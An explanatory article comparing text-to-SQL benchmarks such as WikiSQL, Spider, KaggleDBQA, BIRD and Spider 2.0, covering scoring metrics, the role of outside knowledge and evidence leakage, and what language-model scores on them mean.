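# How text-to-SQL benchmarks differ in outside knowledge, SQL coverage and realism, and what their scores say about language models

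## What is in a text-to-SQL benchmark, and how is an answer scored?

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query that a database can run. Companies, hospitals and governments keep much of their data in relational databases, which arrange it in tables. SQL (Structured Query Language) is the standard language for querying them, but most people who need the answers cannot write SQL. *A Survey of Text-to-SQL in the Era of LLMs*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, describes the goal as a query that reflects what the user meant and returns the appropriate results when run.

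Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure how well a system translates questions into SQL. Five come up often: WikiSQL (2017), Spider (2018), KaggleDBQA (2021), BIRD (2023) and Spider 2.0 (2024). They differ a good deal but share a basic design, which can be explained with two small tables.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Spider*, take one of their sample questions from a database of stadiums and concerts. The tables below imitate that database with invented rows. The first table is `stadium`:

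| stadium_id | name | capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Northfield | 12,000 |
| 2 | Harbour Park | 30,000 |
| 3 | Old Mill | 8,000 |

The second is `concert`:

| concert_id | stadium_id | title | year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Spring Gala | 2014 |
| 2 | 2 | Jazz Night | 2014 |
| 3 | 2 | Folk Day | 2015 |
| 4 | 3 | Brass Night | 2015 |

Each column holds one kind of fact, and each row holds the facts about one thing, here a stadium or a concert. Both tables have a `stadium_id` column. In `stadium` it is the primary key, meaning that no two rows share a value, so the number 2 identifies only Harbour Park. In `concert` it is a foreign key, meaning that it refers to a row in another table. It links Jazz Night to Harbour Park without repeating the stadium's name and capacity. The database's schema lists its tables and columns and the keys that link the tables.

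Now take the question "Which stadiums held a concert in 2014?" The names are in one table and the years in the other, so the query has to bring the two together:

```sql
SELECT stadium.name
FROM stadium JOIN concert
  ON stadium.stadium_id = concert.stadium_id
WHERE concert.year = 2014
```

The `JOIN` pairs each concert with the stadium that has the same `stadium_id`, the `WHERE` keeps only the rows for 2014, and the `SELECT` picks the column to return. The query returns two names, Northfield and Harbour Park. Writing such a query is mostly a matter of matching the words of the question to the right tables and columns, which researchers call schema linking. It is easy here because the columns have plain names.

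A benchmark item consists of the question, the database and the gold query, which is the query that the benchmark's annotators recorded as the right answer. The system under test receives the question and the schema, sometimes with a few sample values, and has to produce a query of its own. Some items come with documentation too. Lee, Polozov and Richardson (2021), in *KaggleDBQA*, supply descriptions of the columns, from which a system can learn that `t_fed_rev` means the total federal revenue that reaches a school district through the state. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, the paper that introduced BIRD, go further and attach a sentence of outside information, the "evidence", to questions that need it. They write the task as

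$$Y = f(Q, D, K \mid \theta)$$

where Q is the question, D the database, K the external knowledge, θ the parameters of the model and Y the SQL query that comes out. External knowledge here means information that the query depends on but that is in neither the question, the schema nor the stored values. Without K, the formula describes the task in WikiSQL and Spider.

### Exact match and execution accuracy

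Scoring a prediction by comparing it with the gold query letter by letter penalizes harmless differences. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017), the paper that introduced WikiSQL, gives the example of a question about males older than 18. Two queries can test age and gender in opposite orders and still return the same people. The paper therefore reports two scores, one for queries identical to the gold query as strings and one for queries that return the correct result.

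Yu and colleagues replaced string comparison with a more forgiving metric, which they called exact matching. They split each query into its `SELECT`, `WHERE`, `GROUP BY` and `ORDER BY` clauses and its list of SQL keywords, and treated each part as a set, so that the order of columns in a `SELECT` clause or conditions in a `WHERE` clause makes no difference. A prediction is an exact match if every part equals the corresponding part of the gold query. The metric checks that the query filters on the right column with the right operator, but ignores values such as the year 2014. Yu and colleagues argued that structure was the more pressing problem, because the parsers of the time handled it so badly, and that users generally know which values they want.

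Execution accuracy disregards the text of the query altogether. The scorer runs the predicted query and the gold query on the same database and compares what comes back. In the notation of Li and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(V_n, \hat{V}_n)$$

N is the number of questions, $V_n$ is the result of the gold query for question n, and $\hat{V}_n$ is the result of the predicted query. The term $\mathbb{1}(V_n, \hat{V}_n)$ equals 1 if the two results are the same and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of questions with matching results.

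Suppose a test has two items, the question about 2014 and the same question about 2015. For 2014 a system predicts:

```sql
SELECT name FROM stadium
WHERE stadium_id IN
  (SELECT stadium_id FROM concert WHERE year = 2014)
```

This query uses a sub-query, a query nested inside another query, instead of a join. The sub-query collects the numbers of the stadiums with a concert in 2014, and the outer query looks up their names. The result is Northfield and Harbour Park, the same as the gold query's, so the item scores 1 on execution. For 2015, the system's query matches the gold query's structure but has the wrong year, `concert.year = 2014`. It returns Northfield and Harbour Park instead of Harbour Park and Old Mill, so the item scores 0. Execution accuracy across the two items is (1 + 0) / 2, or 50%.

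Exact match also gives 50%, but with the opposite verdicts: the first prediction fails because its `WHERE` clause and keywords differ from those of the gold query, and the second passes because only a value is wrong. Yu and colleagues kept value errors out of their execution test by giving systems the right values, which the systems then had to put in the right places. They recommended using both metrics because exact match rejects correct queries with an unfamiliar structure, while execution accuracy can accept a wrong query that happens to return the right result. Both metrics also depend on the gold query being correct.

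"The same result" also needs a definition. If Harbour Park had a second concert in 2014, the gold query would list that stadium twice, while the version with the sub-query would list it once. BIRD's annotators treated such repeats inconsistently. Some routinely removed repeated rows, while others did so only when the question asked for different or distinct items. Li and colleagues therefore compared results as sets, which ignores repeated rows and row order. This means a badly sorted answer passes even when the question specifies an order, though they estimate that such questions make up less than 1% of BIRD.

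*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the comparison in another way. It counts a prediction as right if the predicted result contains every column that matters in the gold result, even if it also contains others. A system that returned each stadium's capacity next to its name would fail on BIRD but pass here. The benchmark allows extra columns because realistic requests seldom specify which columns to return. For a request to report on the year's performance of seven technology stocks, the scorer checks only the stock symbols and the price changes. In the full version of Spider 2.0, the answer may also be text or a modified database, so Lei and colleagues instead report a success rate, the share of tasks whose output passes a checking script.

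Readers therefore need to know which metric produced a published score. Lee and colleagues report that the best exact-match score on Spider rose from 12.4% to 70.5% in the two years after its release. Li and colleagues report that the best execution accuracy on Spider rose from 53.5% to 85.3% over three years. The two series shouldn't be joined into one curve, because they use different metrics.

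### Testing on unfamiliar databases

All five benchmarks are "cross-domain", meaning that the test databases are absent from the training data, so a system has to handle tables and columns it did not see in training. Most older datasets used a single database for both training and testing. They also had few distinct queries, and their builders enlarged them by writing some four to ten differently worded questions for each query. The same gold query could then appear in both the training and test data, so a system could do well by memorising query templates and choosing among them.

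Yu and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They divided the same data once at random, so that questions about one database could appear in both the training and test data, and once by database, with 146 databases for training, 20 for development and 40 for the test. TypeSQL, the best parser under the random division, fell from 33.0% exact match to 8.2% under the division by database. SQLNet, another parser, fell from 18.3% to 12.4%, which put it ahead of TypeSQL. Much of TypeSQL's lead had come from familiarity with particular databases. This is good evidence for the cross-domain design, because a test on familiar databases would have ranked the two parsers in the wrong order for anyone who planned to use them on a new one.

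### The five benchmarks

Zhong and colleagues at Salesforce Research built **WikiSQL** to provide enough data to train a neural network, because existing collections were about ten times too small. They took tables from Wikipedia and generated six random queries for each, all following one simple pattern and using only that table. A template turned each query into a clumsy question, which crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rewrote in natural English. Two other workers then checked that the rewritten question kept the original meaning.

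Yu and colleagues at Yale built **Spider** to test whether a parser could handle complex queries and new databases at the same time. They thought WikiSQL was too simple and the older datasets too narrow. Eleven computer science students spent about 1,000 hours writing and reviewing questions and queries for 200 databases with several tables each. About 70 of the databases came from university courses, SQL tutorials, textbooks and files on the web. About 40 were published schemas that the team filled with mostly artificial data, and the other 90 combined tables from WikiSQL.

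Lee and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, built **KaggleDBQA** because they suspected that Spider made the task look easier than it is in practice. They chose eight databases from Kaggle, a site where data scientists share datasets, and kept the obscure column names. Twenty annotators, who did not need to know SQL, wrote 400 questions after seeing descriptions of the columns instead of their names. SQL experts then wrote the queries. The team kept 272 questions after removing the rest, including yes/no questions and some that SQL cannot express.

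**BIRD.** Li and colleagues, most of them at the University of Hong Kong and Alibaba, shifted the focus from the schema to the stored data. They wanted large, untidy databases, questions that required outside knowledge, and a measure of how fast the queries run. Of their 95 databases, 32% came from Kaggle and 48% from a repository of research databases in Prague. The team assembled the remaining 20% from open tables. Native English speakers wrote the questions. Two SQL annotators then answered each question independently, and experts helped where the results differed. The project cost $97,654.

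**Spider 2.0**, by Lei and colleagues, is designed to reproduce the work of data engineers in companies. Its databases come mainly from BigQuery and Snowflake, two cloud services that each have their own dialect, or version, of SQL. The team chose only databases with more than 200 columns or with fields nested inside columns. Annotators took queries from real tutorials, forums and software projects, rewrote them, and then wrote questions to fit. The full benchmark has 632 tasks, in which a system can explore files and run trial queries. Two simpler versions, Lite and Snow, have 547 tasks each and require only a query. The XLANG Lab, which runs the benchmark's website, now offers Lite, Snow and a separate set of 68 data-transformation tasks, so recent results may not refer to the original 632.

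The table compares the five benchmarks. For the first four, the counts of examples, databases, tables and rows come from Li and colleagues. The column and function data, and everything on Spider 2.0, come from Lei and colleagues. One cell is empty because Lei and colleagues compare databases by columns, not tables.

| Benchmark | Examples | Databases | Tables per database | Columns per database | Rows per database | Functions per query | External knowledge needed |
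|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | 80,654 | 26,521 | 1 | 6.3 | 17 | 0.0 | No |
| Spider | 10,181 | 200 | 5.1 | 27.1 | 2,000 | 0.0 | No |
| KaggleDBQA | 272 | 8 | 2.3 | 23.4 | 280,000 | 0.0 | Yes |
| BIRD | 12,751 | 95 | 7.3 | 54.2 | 549,000 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Spider 2.0 | 632 | 213 | – | 743.5 | 5.27 billion | 7.1 | Yes |

Li and colleagues include training data in their counts, while Lei and colleagues count only the test portion, which gives 15,878 examples and 5,230 databases for WikiSQL, 2,147 examples and 40 databases for Spider, and 1,789 examples and 15 databases for BIRD. Spider 2.0 has about a third as many test examples as BIRD and many more test databases, so the two are closer in size than BIRD's total of 12,751 examples suggests.

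Papers also differ in how they measure the use of functions. Li and colleagues record only whether a benchmark uses them, and in their comparison only BIRD does. Lei and colleagues give the average number per query, which for Spider and BIRD they took from the development sets because they had no access to the test sets. Their average for WikiSQL is zero, but WikiSQL queries can contain `COUNT`, `MIN` and `MAX`, so the figure makes sense only if it leaves out such basic aggregates. That leaves operations such as extracting a year from a date or rounding a number.

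Published figures also differ in smaller, harmless ways. Zhong and colleagues report 24,241 tables for WikiSQL, while later papers list 26,521 databases. Yu and colleagues report 27.6 columns per database for Spider, slightly more than the figure above. The average of 812 columns sometimes given for Spider 2.0 as a whole is for the Snow version.

### From trained parsers to general language models

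WikiSQL, Spider and KaggleDBQA were built when text-to-SQL systems were parsers, models that learned this one task from thousands of questions paired with queries. Liu and colleagues divide the field's history into four stages: hand-written rules, neural networks, language models pre-trained on general text and then adapted to the task, and today's large language models. These three benchmarks fit the middle two stages. WikiSQL and Spider each included a large training set as well as a test set. KaggleDBQA was too small to provide a large training set, so Lee and colleagues evaluated parsers trained on Spider and released 30% of the questions on each database (6 to 15 questions) for final adaptation.

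Li and colleagues tested both specially trained and general models on BIRD. They trained versions of T5, an older language model, on its 9,428 training examples. The general models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, received the schema and the question in a prompt and had no training on the benchmark. Li and colleagues also ran the same models on Spider. A year later, Lei and colleagues tested methods built on GPT-4o on Spider, BIRD and the simpler versions of their own benchmark. Researchers now normally use the test portion of these datasets to evaluate models that were not built for text-to-SQL. They leave the training portion unused or take a few worked examples from it for the prompt.

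The builders of a benchmark can keep its test databases out of its training set, but they can't control what a general language model was pre-trained on, which weakens the cross-domain guarantee. WikiSQL's tables come from Wikipedia and KaggleDBQA's from a public website, so a model may have seen either during pre-training. To reduce this risk, Li and colleagues built 15 new databases for BIRD's test set and kept that set hidden. Lei and colleagues, whose queries came from public pages, had annotators change the conditions or the form of the answer in 84.2% of the examples, and the meaning of the question in 42%.

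## Which questions need knowledge that the database does not hold?

A model can find much of what it needs in the question and the schema. These are enough for "Which stadiums have a capacity above 10,000?", because the stadium table has a `capacity` column and the question gives the number. In "How many concerts did Harbour Park host?", Harbour Park is not a column name, so the model has to look at the stored rows, or guess, to find that it is a value in the `name` column. "Which large stadiums had no concert in 2015?" needs knowledge from outside the database, which holds every stadium's capacity but no definition of "large". The model must know the cutoff or be told it.

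Even people who write SQL well can get a query wrong when they don't know how the dataset defines a word. Gan, Chen and Purver (2021), in *Exploring Underexplored Limitations of Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Generalization*, asked five computer science graduate students to write the query for "how many major cities are there?", a question from an older geography dataset called GeoQuery. None of the five got it right, because they didn't know that "major" in GeoQuery means a population above 150,000.

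A model can sometimes infer what a code means from the data, even when the database doesn't define it. One of BIRD's databases records basketball players' positions in a column called `pos`, where C stands for center. The database contains the C but doesn't link it to the word "center", so that link is external knowledge. A model that lists the distinct values in the column will probably work it out, but it would have a harder time if the designers had numbered the positions from 1 to 5.

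### How WikiSQL and Spider keep outside knowledge out

WikiSQL's questions don't rely on outside knowledge because Zhong and colleagues generated each query before anyone worded the question. Their program took the columns from the table's header and the values from the cells below or, for numbers, from anywhere between the column's lowest and highest entries. The template question therefore already contained every part of the query. The crowd worker who reworded it saw it next to the first four rows of the table, so nobody had a reason to bring in a definition or a business rule.

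A typical result is "How many CFL teams are from York College?", where the gold query counts the entries under `CFL Team` in rows whose `College` is York. Zhong and colleagues designed their parsers to use this overlap between question and query. Their baseline chose each word of a query from a needlessly large vocabulary. Restricting the choice to the words of the question, the column names and a short list of SQL keywords raised execution accuracy from 35.9% to 53.3%. A parser restricted in this way could not produce the number 150,000 from a question that only mentions "major cities".

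The rewording did create a small need for ordinary knowledge. One question is "in what year did a plymouth vehicle win on february 9?", and the gold query has a condition on the column `manufacturer`, a word that does not appear in the question. Anyone who knows that Plymouth was a make of car can pick the right column, and so can a model that can search the table for the name. The parsers in the paper saw only the column names, and all three that Zhong and colleagues compared on this question matched Plymouth to the date or race time column.

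People wrote Spider's questions, and people use outside knowledge without noticing, so Yu and colleagues needed an explicit rule. They excluded questions that require knowledge from outside the database and gave two examples. The first is "Display the employee id for the employees who report to John". The gold query finds John's employee number in a sub-query and then returns everyone whose `manager_id` equals that number. The schema has a `manager_id` column, but nothing in it connects "report to" with having a manager. The second example is "How long is X's life length?", assuming a table with columns for the years of birth and death. The answer is `death_year - birth_year`, which requires a system to know what a length of life is and express it as a subtraction.

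Yu and colleagues admitted that the second question is easy for humans, but they left such cases to future research because they wanted a feasible task that concentrated on parsing, the step from the structure of a sentence to the structure of a query. The choice made sense in 2018, because a parser that fails on the question about John might have trouble with either the sub-query or the meaning of "report to". A benchmark meant to measure how well parsers handle sub-queries is easier to interpret if it leaves out phrases like "report to".

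Two other rules served the same purpose. The team spelled out abbreviated column names, which also made the databases less realistic. It also banned vague words. An annotator could not ask for the "most popular" class at a university, since popularity could also refer to ratings, and had to ask for the class with the most students instead. Yu and colleagues treated this as a rule about ambiguity, but it also keeps out a good deal of outside knowledge, because words like "popular", "large" and "major" depend on a definition that somebody has to supply.

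### Spider-DK: knowledge that slipped through

The rule did not hold completely. Gan and colleagues went through Spider's training questions and found five types of what they called domain knowledge:

- A question about a teacher's "name" requires two columns, the first name and the last name.
- "From old to young" means ascending order for dates of birth but descending order for ages.
- "The US" in a question corresponds to the stored value `USA`, and a "French singer" is one whose country is France.
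- A single word can stand for a condition on a yes/no column, as when students who "got accepted" are those with `decision = 'yes'`.
- A column called `max_speed` can tempt a parser into applying the function `MAX` to it.

The last of these is a parsing trap, and Gan and colleagues conceded that it does not look like domain knowledge. Most people would call the others common sense. To test them, the team built Spider-DK from 535 items in Spider's development set, leaving 270 unchanged and altering 265 so that each needed some knowledge of these types. For example, they changed "Compute the average age of dogs" to "Compute the average age of abandoned dogs" and added the condition `abandoned_y = 1` to the gold query.

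The original results are now history, since they come from specially trained parsers of 2021. All are exact-match scores:

| Parser | Original Spider versions of the 535 items | Spider-DK, all 535 items | Spider-DK, 265 altered items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 46.2% | 26.0% | 6.8% |
| IRNet | 53.8% | 33.1% | 19.2% |
| RAT-SQL | 61.1% | 35.8% | 16.6% |
| RAT-SQL + BERT | 73.3% | 40.9% | 19.6% |
| RAT-SQL + GAP | 67.8% | 44.1% | 27.1% |

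RAT-SQL + GAP, the best of the five on Spider-DK, matched the gold query on 98.4% of 125 training examples that involved domain knowledge, but it had fitted those examples without learning the knowledge. For example, "old to young" appeared more often with ages in the training data, which need descending order, and the parser wrongly sorted dates of birth in descending order too.

Exact match also made part of the test easier than it looks, because the metric ignores values. For "American airline names", a parser only had to add a condition on the `country` column, and it would have passed even if it had written "American" where the database has `USA`. That may be one reason why RAT-SQL + GAP did best on this type, with 53.4%. It scored 7.9% on the omitted columns, such as the teacher's first and last names.

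Spider-Realistic is a related variant of Spider whose questions avoid column names. Wizwand, a site that collects published benchmark results, lists an execution accuracy of 88.6% on it for FineStep, a recent method. This figure can't be used as a Spider-DK score, because Spider-Realistic tests schema linking rather than domain knowledge and the metric is also different.

### The four kinds of knowledge in BIRD

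BIRD's builders went looking for the sort of question that Yu and colleagues had thrown out. Li and colleagues sorted the necessary knowledge into four kinds and counted how many questions involve each. The examples are theirs, slightly shortened:

| Kind of knowledge | Example question | What the query needs | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value illustration | Among the weekly issuance accounts, how many have a loan of under 200,000? | `frequency = 'POPLATEK TYDNE'` | 70.1% |
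| Numeric reasoning | What percentage of the posts with a score of over 20 belong to an elder user? | The formula for a percentage, and `Age > 65` | 24.5% |
| Domain knowledge | Which patients had two or more tests with a hematocrit level above the normal range? | `HCT > 52` | 23.6% |
| Synonym | How many clients who opened accounts in the Jesenik branch were women? | `gender = 'F'` | 7.2% |

The shares add up to 125.4% because one question can need several kinds of knowledge. The question about elder users needs both a formula and a definition of "elder". In the question about women, a model has to connect "women" to "female" and "female" to the code F, and find the branch's name in the column `A2`. From these figures, the share of BIRD's questions that need some outside knowledge could be anywhere from 70.1% to 100%.

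Value illustration, by far the largest kind, explains how a database encodes its contents. The query contains `POPLATEK TYDNE`, Czech for something like "weekly fee", because the people who built that database wrote in Czech. A finance textbook would not help a model find this value, but the model could list the distinct values of `frequency` and translate them. So most BIRD questions that "need external knowledge" need information about how one particular database stores its data. Part of that information is already in the description file that comes with each BIRD database, which gives the full names of columns and explains values whose wording differs from the question's.

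Domain knowledge is closer to what "external knowledge" suggests, but even here the general fact may not be enough. Hematocrit is the share of blood made up of red cells, and a language model may well be able to give a roughly normal range. But the gold query uses a threshold of 52, and reference ranges vary between laboratories and between men and women. A doctor who chose another sensible threshold could get the answer wrong. The same is true of 65 as the age at which a user becomes "elder".

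Some of this knowledge is a business rule. In an example on BIRD's website, the bank lets only the owner of an account take out a loan, so the query must include the condition `account.type = 'OWNER'`. Inspecting the column's values doesn't help much, because a model can find `OWNER` there but nothing in the data indicates that the query should filter on it.

Numeric reasoning hardly counts as missing information, since any large language model can define a percentage. The difficulty is in expressing it in SQL over the right rows. Li and colleagues use the category for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and combinations of these, such as percentages. Spider's length-of-life question would belong here. When Li and colleagues compared GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude 2 in 2023, all three were noticeably weaker on ranking and numeric computation than on domain knowledge, synonyms and value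 illustration. They attributed the better results to what the models had learned in pre-training.

Teams also differ on which questions need outside knowledge. Li and colleagues class ranking among the fundamental questions, which need no understanding of the stored values. Their example is "What are the titles of the top 5 posts with the highest popularity?" The gold query sorts by `ViewCount`, which assumes that popularity means views. Yu and colleagues rejected a question about a "popular" class because it required the same kind of assumption.

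### Documentation in KaggleDBQA and Spider 2.0

KaggleDBQA takes its outside knowledge from existing documentation. Lee and colleagues chose only databases that came with descriptions of their tables and columns, written for people who wanted to use the data. Some of these descriptions include a data dictionary, which lists what each coded value stands for. One question is about the Wisconsin school district that received the most "federal revenue" through the state. The right column is `t_fed_rev`, which a good guesser might work out from its name. But two other columns also hold federal revenue through the state, `c14` for a programme called Title 1 and `c15` for child nutrition. Only the descriptions show that `t_fed_rev` is the total and includes the other two.

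The table in that example identifies Wisconsin only by its state code, 50. Unlike the letter C for center, this code can be looked up with a join, because a second table in the database pairs each code with a state name. Whether a code requires external knowledge can therefore depend on whether the database also stores its meaning.

A model has to use the meaning of the column descriptions to choose the right columns, because matching words is unreliable. Lee and colleagues compared the words of each question with the column descriptions, leaving out common words such as "the". Of the columns that the gold queries use, 56% had a description that shared at least one word with the question, but so did an average of 4.7 irrelevant columns per question. When they required a match of two consecutive words, the irrelevant columns fell to 1.3 per question, but the share of gold-query columns that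 matched also fell, to 21%.

In Spider 2.0 the knowledge can take up a whole document. One task requires the number and percentage of website sessions from each traffic channel in December 2020. The database records where each visit came from but has no column for the channel. The accompanying document defines 18 channels, and the model has to turn all 18 definitions into query conditions. A visit belongs to "Paid Social", for example, if its source is on a list of social networks and its medium matches a pattern for paid advertising. Another document explains how to tell a page that lists products from a page about a single product, so that the model can calculate how often visitors go from one to the other. For a third task, annotators found a document with a formula for a patent's originality, which depends on how many technical fields its cited patents come from.

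These documents are much longer than a BIRD evidence sentence but also much rarer. Lei and colleagues report that 82 of the 632 tasks (13%) come with documentation. Another 78 tasks are data-transformation projects in which the system has to find the definitions in the project's own files. In one case Lei and colleagues describe, a model failed to classify a company's monthly recurring revenue because it never explored the file `mrr.md`.

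### LiveSQLBench's linked knowledge base

The team behind BIRD has since built LiveSQLBench, a continuously updated benchmark that organises outside knowledge differently. Each database has what *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes as a "hierarchical knowledge base", a collection of entries that can depend on one another. In an example from *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), which builds on LiveSQLBench, an entry called AVS depends on two others, IF and CPI. The entries form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that each entry points to those it relies on and no chain of pointers leads back to its start.

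An invented example shows what this adds. Suppose the concert table also recorded the number of tickets sold, and the knowledge base held three entries:

1. Occupancy is tickets sold divided by the stadium's capacity.
2. A full house is a concert with an occupancy above 95%.
3. A headline venue is a stadium with at least three full houses in a year.

For "Which stadiums were headline venues in 2014?", a model has to start at the third entry, follow it to the second and then to the first, and combine all three in one query. If it stops early, it will use the term "full house" without the definition needed to compute one. In BIRD, an annotator has already attached the relevant fact to the question, whereas a model that receives all the entries in a linked knowledge base must also select the relevant ones.

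The BIRD team plans to include 50 new databases in each release, each with its own knowledge base, so definitions that a model memorised from one release should be of little use in the next. birdsql's *Open-Source Agentic RL for SQL Tasks*, on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, lists three releases of LiveSQLBench, with 270, 600 and 480 items.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Published comparisons reduce all of this to a tick or a cross. Li and colleagues have a column headed "Knowledge" in their table of benchmarks, and Lei and colleagues have one headed "External Knowledge". The two tables agree wherever they overlap, but the evidence behind each entry is less uniform:

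| Benchmark | Published entry | Knowledge that the queries depend on | Form in which it comes | How common it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | No | Hardly any; now and then an ordinary fact that came in with the rewording | None | No published count |
| Spider | No | Some common sense, in spite of the rule | None | No published count |
| KaggleDBQA | Yes | Meanings of columns and codes | Descriptions of columns, original documentation | All 8 databases have documentation |
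| BIRD | Yes | Mostly codes; also formulas, definitions and synonyms | A sentence of evidence, description files | At least 70.1% of questions |
| Spider 2.0 | Yes | Classification rules, formulas, definitions | Documents, project files | 82 of 632 tasks with documents, 78 with project files |

A tick can therefore mean that most questions involve a short code, or that about one task in eight needs a page of rules. Someone who wants to know whether a model can apply a company's written definitions would learn more from the 82 documented tasks in Spider 2.0 than from the thousands of BIRD questions about codes, even though BIRD's overall share is several times higher. A cross doesn't mean that no questions need outside knowledge, since Gan and colleagues found some that do in Spider. In one place, Li and colleagues describe questions that need outside knowledge about stored values as exclusive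 to BIRD, although their own table gives KaggleDBQA a tick. They seem to be using a narrower meaning there, and the two statements are compatible if KaggleDBQA's documentation is needed mainly to understand its columns.

The need for outside knowledge depends as much on the system being tested as on the benchmark, which a yes-or-no entry also fails to show. In 2021, parsers needed help to connect "American" with the United States. IRNet, which could look up everyday facts in ConceptNet, got 42.4% of Spider-DK's value synonyms right, while the otherwise stronger RAT-SQL had no such resource and got 26.0%. A current language model already has that knowledge. It can also interpret "reports to" and calculate how long someone lived, so the questions that Yu and colleagues excluded for needing outside knowledge would now be among the easy ones. Its training data may even cover the traffic channels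 in Spider 2.0, since annotators collected the queries and their reference material from public sources.

A language model can apply a company's private definition only if it is given the document that contains it. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *EntSQL* that Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0 largely overlook this kind of private business knowledge. They built a benchmark in which the model must find the knowledge it needs in long company documents.

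## What does a score measure when the missing knowledge is supplied?

Li and colleagues ran most of their models on BIRD with and without the evidence sentences. The questions, databases and gold queries were the same, so the difference between a model's two scores shows how much the evidence helped. Later work has mostly reported only scores with evidence. In *DIVER*, Nan, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted 52 methods on BIRD's leaderboard and found scores without evidence for only five.

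BIRD's evidence is unusually helpful because it consists of the outside knowledge that annotators used to write the gold queries. Experts then checked that each question and its evidence together were enough to produce the gold query, and corrected any evidence that was insufficient. Researchers call such a source an oracle, meaning that it contains the information the right answer depends on, selected by someone who already knew the answer.

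To answer one BIRD question, a model must find the highest "eligible free rate" for students in the schools of Alameda County. The evidence supplied with the question defines this rate as `Free Meal Count (K-12)` / `Enrollment (K-12)`, and the gold query returns that same fraction. A model can copy the expression, add a condition for the county and take the highest value. Nan and colleagues call this "answer leakage" and measured extensive overlap between evidence and gold queries across BIRD's development set.

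A user who could write that sentence would know the names of two columns and how to combine them, which is most of what they would need to write the query. Yun and Lee (2025), in *SEED*, object that expecting this of users defeats the purpose of text-to-SQL, which is to serve people who don't know the database. Their objection is strong for codes such as `POPLATEK TYDNE`, which are the most common kind of knowledge in BIRD, but weaker for a definition such as "elder means over 65", which a user might well volunteer.

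Scores with evidence show roughly how well a model can write SQL once it knows what the words mean, and Nan and colleagues treat them as a practical upper bound. But they can mislead as a forecast of how well the model will do without evidence. CodeS-7B, a small model trained with BIRD's evidence, scored 57.17% when it received evidence and 41.72% in a test that removed the leakage. A version trained without evidence scored 44.98% on that second test. Someone choosing between the two by the usual score would have picked the one that did worse without the annotators' help.

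### The 2023 scores of GPT-4 and of people

Li and colleagues also measured how well people did. These are execution accuracies on BIRD's hidden test set in 2023:

| | Without evidence | With evidence | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 24.71% | 33.04% | 8.33 |
| ChatGPT | 26.77% | 39.30% | 12.53 |
| Claude 2 | 34.60% | 49.02% | 14.42 |
| GPT-4 | 34.88% | 54.89% | 20.01 |
| Humans | 72.37% | 92.96% | 20.59 |

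The models are long out of date, and one trained in 2026 has matched the human figure on a corrected set of BIRD questions. But the pattern is still worth examining, because GPT-4 and the humans gained almost the same number of points when given the missing knowledge.

The equal gains imply that missing knowledge wasn't the only reason GPT-4 scored below people. It was 37.5 points behind when neither had the evidence and 38.1 points behind when both did. Most of the gap must have come from skills the evidence doesn't supply, such as finding the right tables or building a complicated query.

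Without the evidence, GPT-4 got 65.1% of the questions wrong and people got 27.6% wrong. Supplying it removed about 31% of GPT-4's errors and 75% of the human ones, so GPT-4 may not have used the evidence as well as people did, even though both gained about 20 percentage points in accuracy. One likely reason is that many questions are hard in two ways. If a question needs both an obscure code and a difficult join, a model that can't write the join will still get the question wrong when it is given the code.

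The totals also don't show that the evidence helped with the same questions. Each gain is a net figure, so the evidence may even have turned some right answers into wrong ones. The gains may also be nearly equal by coincidence. The other models gained much less, and GPT-4 itself gained only 15.45 points on the development set.

The human score without evidence may be the most useful number in the table, because readers can use it to judge the benchmark itself. People who did very well with the evidence scored only about 72% without it. So for roughly a fifth of BIRD's questions, the recorded answer depends on something a competent person would not reliably work out alone. A model that scores far above 72% without evidence might be better than people at predicting what the annotators meant, or it might have been trained on the answers.

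### Newer models without evidence

Nan and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 32.14% on the development set without evidence, close to GPT-4's 30.90% in 2023. They also list a published score of 65.91% for AskData, a March 2025 system built on GPT-4o. A score without evidence therefore depends heavily on the software around the model, as well as on what the model knows.

For later models, the closest comparison comes from *AptMQL-Bench* (2026), which tests eight models with and without BIRD's evidence. Its queries are for MongoDB, a database system that doesn't use SQL, so the scores can't be set beside ordinary BIRD scores, but the differences between the two conditions are informative:

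| Model | Without evidence | With evidence | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.51% | 62.46% | 17.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.71% | 64.72% | 17.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.01% | 67.86% | 15.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.38% | 70.34% | 12.96 |

The gain shrinks as the models get stronger, but this may not mean that stronger models already know more of what the evidence contains, because Opus also had fewer errors left to remove. The evidence eliminated 30% of Opus's errors, 33% of Sonnet's and 33% of Haiku's, about the same share as for GPT-4 in 2023. Scores with and without the evidence rose over those two years, but the evidence remained nearly as useful.

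Memorisation could also inflate scores obtained without evidence, because BIRD's development questions and gold queries are public, and a model that remembers the gold query doesn't need the evidence. *LuthorSQL* (2026) reports that 20.9% of the answers Claude Opus gave on its own matched the text of the gold query. Some of these matches may not come from memorisation, since an easy question may have only one obvious query. *LuthorSQL* also examines 83 questions whose gold result changed when BIRD's team revised the set in 2025. Opus, given candidate queries from a smaller model, matched the old result on 39 and the new one on 26. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but the difference is not statistically significant.

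### KaggleDBQA's alternative: prepare the database first

BIRD's evidence is written for one question at a time. Lee and colleagues proposed giving a system help that an organisation could prepare before anyone asks a question: the existing documentation and about ten example questions with their queries.

The KaggleDBQA paper started with RAT-SQL, which had the highest score on Spider among parsers with public code. Trained on Spider, RAT-SQL reached 65.60% exact match on Spider's test set but only 13.56% on KaggleDBQA. The KaggleDBQA test was zero-shot, meaning the parser had seen no examples from the database it was tested on. With column descriptions and examples from that database, its score rose to 26.77%.

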